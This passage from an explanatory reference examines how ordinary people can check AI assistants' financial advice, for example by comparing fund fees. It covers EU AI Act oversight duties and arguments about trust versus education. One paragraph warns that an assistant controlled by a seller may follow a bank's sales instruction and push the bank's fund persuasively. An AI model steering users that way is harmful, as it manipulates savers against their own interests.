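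The AI Act's duty to support AI literacy still doesn't extend to private users. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes doesn't count as a "deployer", the Act's term for a user with legal duties. The definition of AI literacy includes people affected by AI, but companies have to support literacy only among staff and others who operate AI for them. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot must help its employees understand the system, but has no such duty to its customers.

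The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires people to oversee these systems (Gaube and colleagues), and Article 26 requires the overseers to be competent (the website Agent Liability EU). The 2026 amendments postponed both requirements, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, they will apply to companies and their staff, and the Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must be able to catch.

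| Standard | Who it covers | Does it test whether people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Big Three questions | Adults in surveys | No |
| AI literacy framework | Primary and secondary pupils | Pupils practise it, but there is no exam |
| PISA 2029 | 15-year-olds | Possibly |
| AI Act, duty on AI literacy | Staff of companies that provide or use AI | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | People who oversee them at work, from December 2027 at the earliest | Overseers must be competent, but there is no set test |

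None of these covers how an adult at home checks a chatbot's answer about a fund. The financial test includes such adults but doesn't measure checking, and the standards that deal with checking are for pupils and employees.

### A minimum for the person who asks

The minimum proposed here is this reference's own inference from the evidence. No organisation has adopted it and nobody has tested it. A person can oversee an assistant's advice on a decision if they can do four things:

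1. Recognise that the decision is costly or hard to reverse.
2. Know the one or two quantities that decide it.
3. Find those quantities in a source independent of the assistant.
4. Know when to ask a person instead.

People should decide whether to check based on the size of the decision, because their suspicions are too unreliable, as the car buyers' suspicions were. If an assistant recommends the wrong fund 2% of the time, following it blindly costs the saver 2% of $13,800, or $276, on average. That easily justifies spending ten minutes reading the funds' documents. If the worst outcome is a phone contract that costs $50 too much, the average loss at the same error rate is $1, and most people would reasonably skip the check.

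People can see that a decision is large without understanding compound interest. A rough estimate of $3,000 in extra fees is far below the true loss, but it is enough to make them look more closely. They should be equally careful with any choice whose result they won't see. In theory the saver can switch funds at any time, but people who never find out that they are overpaying have no reason to.

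The second requirement is where subject knowledge is hardest to replace. The quantities differ from one decision to the next:

| Decision | What usually decides it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Two funds that track the same index | The total cost for the amount invested | Each fund's own documents |
| A payday loan | The total repaid by the date the borrower can realistically manage | The loan agreement |
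| A savings account | The interest rate, and how long the bank locks the money away | The bank's own website |
| When to claim a pension | Health, a partner's age, tax and other income, all at once | A pensions specialist |

A person who doesn't know which quantities matter could ask a second assistant how to make this kind of choice before mentioning any recommendation. This might work well for funds, since current models can answer questions about them. But it's untested, and it would fail if the second assistant left out the fee.

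The third requirement is mostly a general skill, and the evidence for it is encouraging. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could consult the original article were much better than the car buyers at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fee is easier to find than the main point of an article, so a saver looking for one should make fewer mistakes.

A saver should ask a person when they can't name the quantities that matter, when there are too many to compare, or when the source still contradicts the assistant after a second look. They need to recognize that they have reached the limit of what they can check, but they don't need to know the answer.

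The procedure is short for the saver with $10,000. The money will stay invested for 30 years, so the choice is worth checking. The saver opens each fund's fact sheet, finds that both funds track the S&P 500 but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 1.1%, and buys the cheaper one. They don't need to understand inflation, calculate 30 years of growth or know how a language model works.

If the funds track different indexes, the rule is no longer enough to choose between them, and the saver should ask someone for help. They should also ask for help if they can't add up each fund's charges, since the fund with the lower management fee may cost more overall.

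This standard is low, but many people would not meet it today. Most participants in the index-fund experiment by Choi, Laibson and Madrian did not meet it, even when the fees were easy to see.

### If assistants become reliable enough

Some people would call even this minimum a waste of time, and they have good arguments. People without help often choose badly even between the two made-up funds, while GPT-5 mini almost always chooses correctly. A developer can correct an error for millions of users at once, whereas a teacher reaches savers one class at a time, and many of them will forget what they learned. People already take medicines and cross bridges without checking the work behind them. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose view Goldman discusses, holds that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to.

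Checking can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 savers look up the fees and catch every wrong recommendation, but also reject 1% of the correct ones because they misread a document. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the savers fix 20 and wrongly reject about 10. If only 0.5% are wrong, they fix 5 and still wrongly reject about 10. Looking things up therefore corrects more decisions than it spoils only if the assistant makes mistakes more often than savers misread. A second look before rejecting the advice would prevent most of the damage, but once the assistant is reliable enough, the check is no longer worth ten minutes.

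For low-stakes everyday questions, assistants may well have reached that level, and a neutral assistant choosing between two simple index funds must be close to it. The argument is much weaker when a seller controls the assistant. A more capable model doesn't make a bank's sales instruction less harmful, and it may make the pitch for the bank's fund more persuasive. Reliable models can also give bad advice to people who leave out something important, as the retired woman did when she didn't mention her husband's health.

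Somebody also has to know which subjects an assistant is reliable on. If independent auditors published error rates for each widely used model by subject, savers could skip checking a model's answers on subjects where its errors were rare enough. They would still have to know who controls the assistant and which facts about themselves to give it.

### The case for a broad education

Others would say that the minimum is far too small. A person who learns two facts about index funds can check one decision, and only if they recognise it when it comes up. Someone who asks an assistant how to invest $10,000 may never wonder whether they should pay off a credit card first, and knowing a rule about fund fees won't prompt them to. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a rule, such as that all S&P 500 funds are interchangeable.

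Knowledge also improves the conversation before the AI makes any error. Roberts, a finance professor at Wharton, argues that "Asking the question is half the battle" and interpreting the answer is the other half. Roberts based this on ChatGPT 3.5, which gave the wrong answer that savings would grow just as much if the owner kept the interest in a safe at home. Current models rarely make such crude mistakes, but how people ask still matters. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, messages from less literate people still led to less wealth. Stanford IFDM has tested short stories about interest, inflation and risk, and its results suggest that people need to understand all three together to make better decisions in complex situations.

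Low test scores don't refute this view. Yakoboski and colleagues report that in ten years of the 28-question test, US adults have never averaged more than 52%, and that the share who answer seven or fewer correctly has risen from 20% to 25% since 2017. But Kaiser and Lusardi found that only about 14% of US adults said they had received financial education at school, so most test-takers never had the broad education in question.

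The trials are a better guide, and they found modest gains in knowledge that were smaller after six months. A longer and better course might produce larger gains. But a student who takes one at seventeen today won't turn forty until about 2049, and people choosing pension funds now need help sooner.

The minimum a person must know grows with the number of decisions, as supporters of broad education point out. An adult might face a dozen large financial choices in a lifetime. If each requires knowing two quantities, that makes 24 things to know, close to the 28 questions on the test. But people need only two at a time, and a pension provider or lender can print those two on the form. People would still have to remember to stop and check before a large decision, and schools could teach that habit without first covering all of personal finance.
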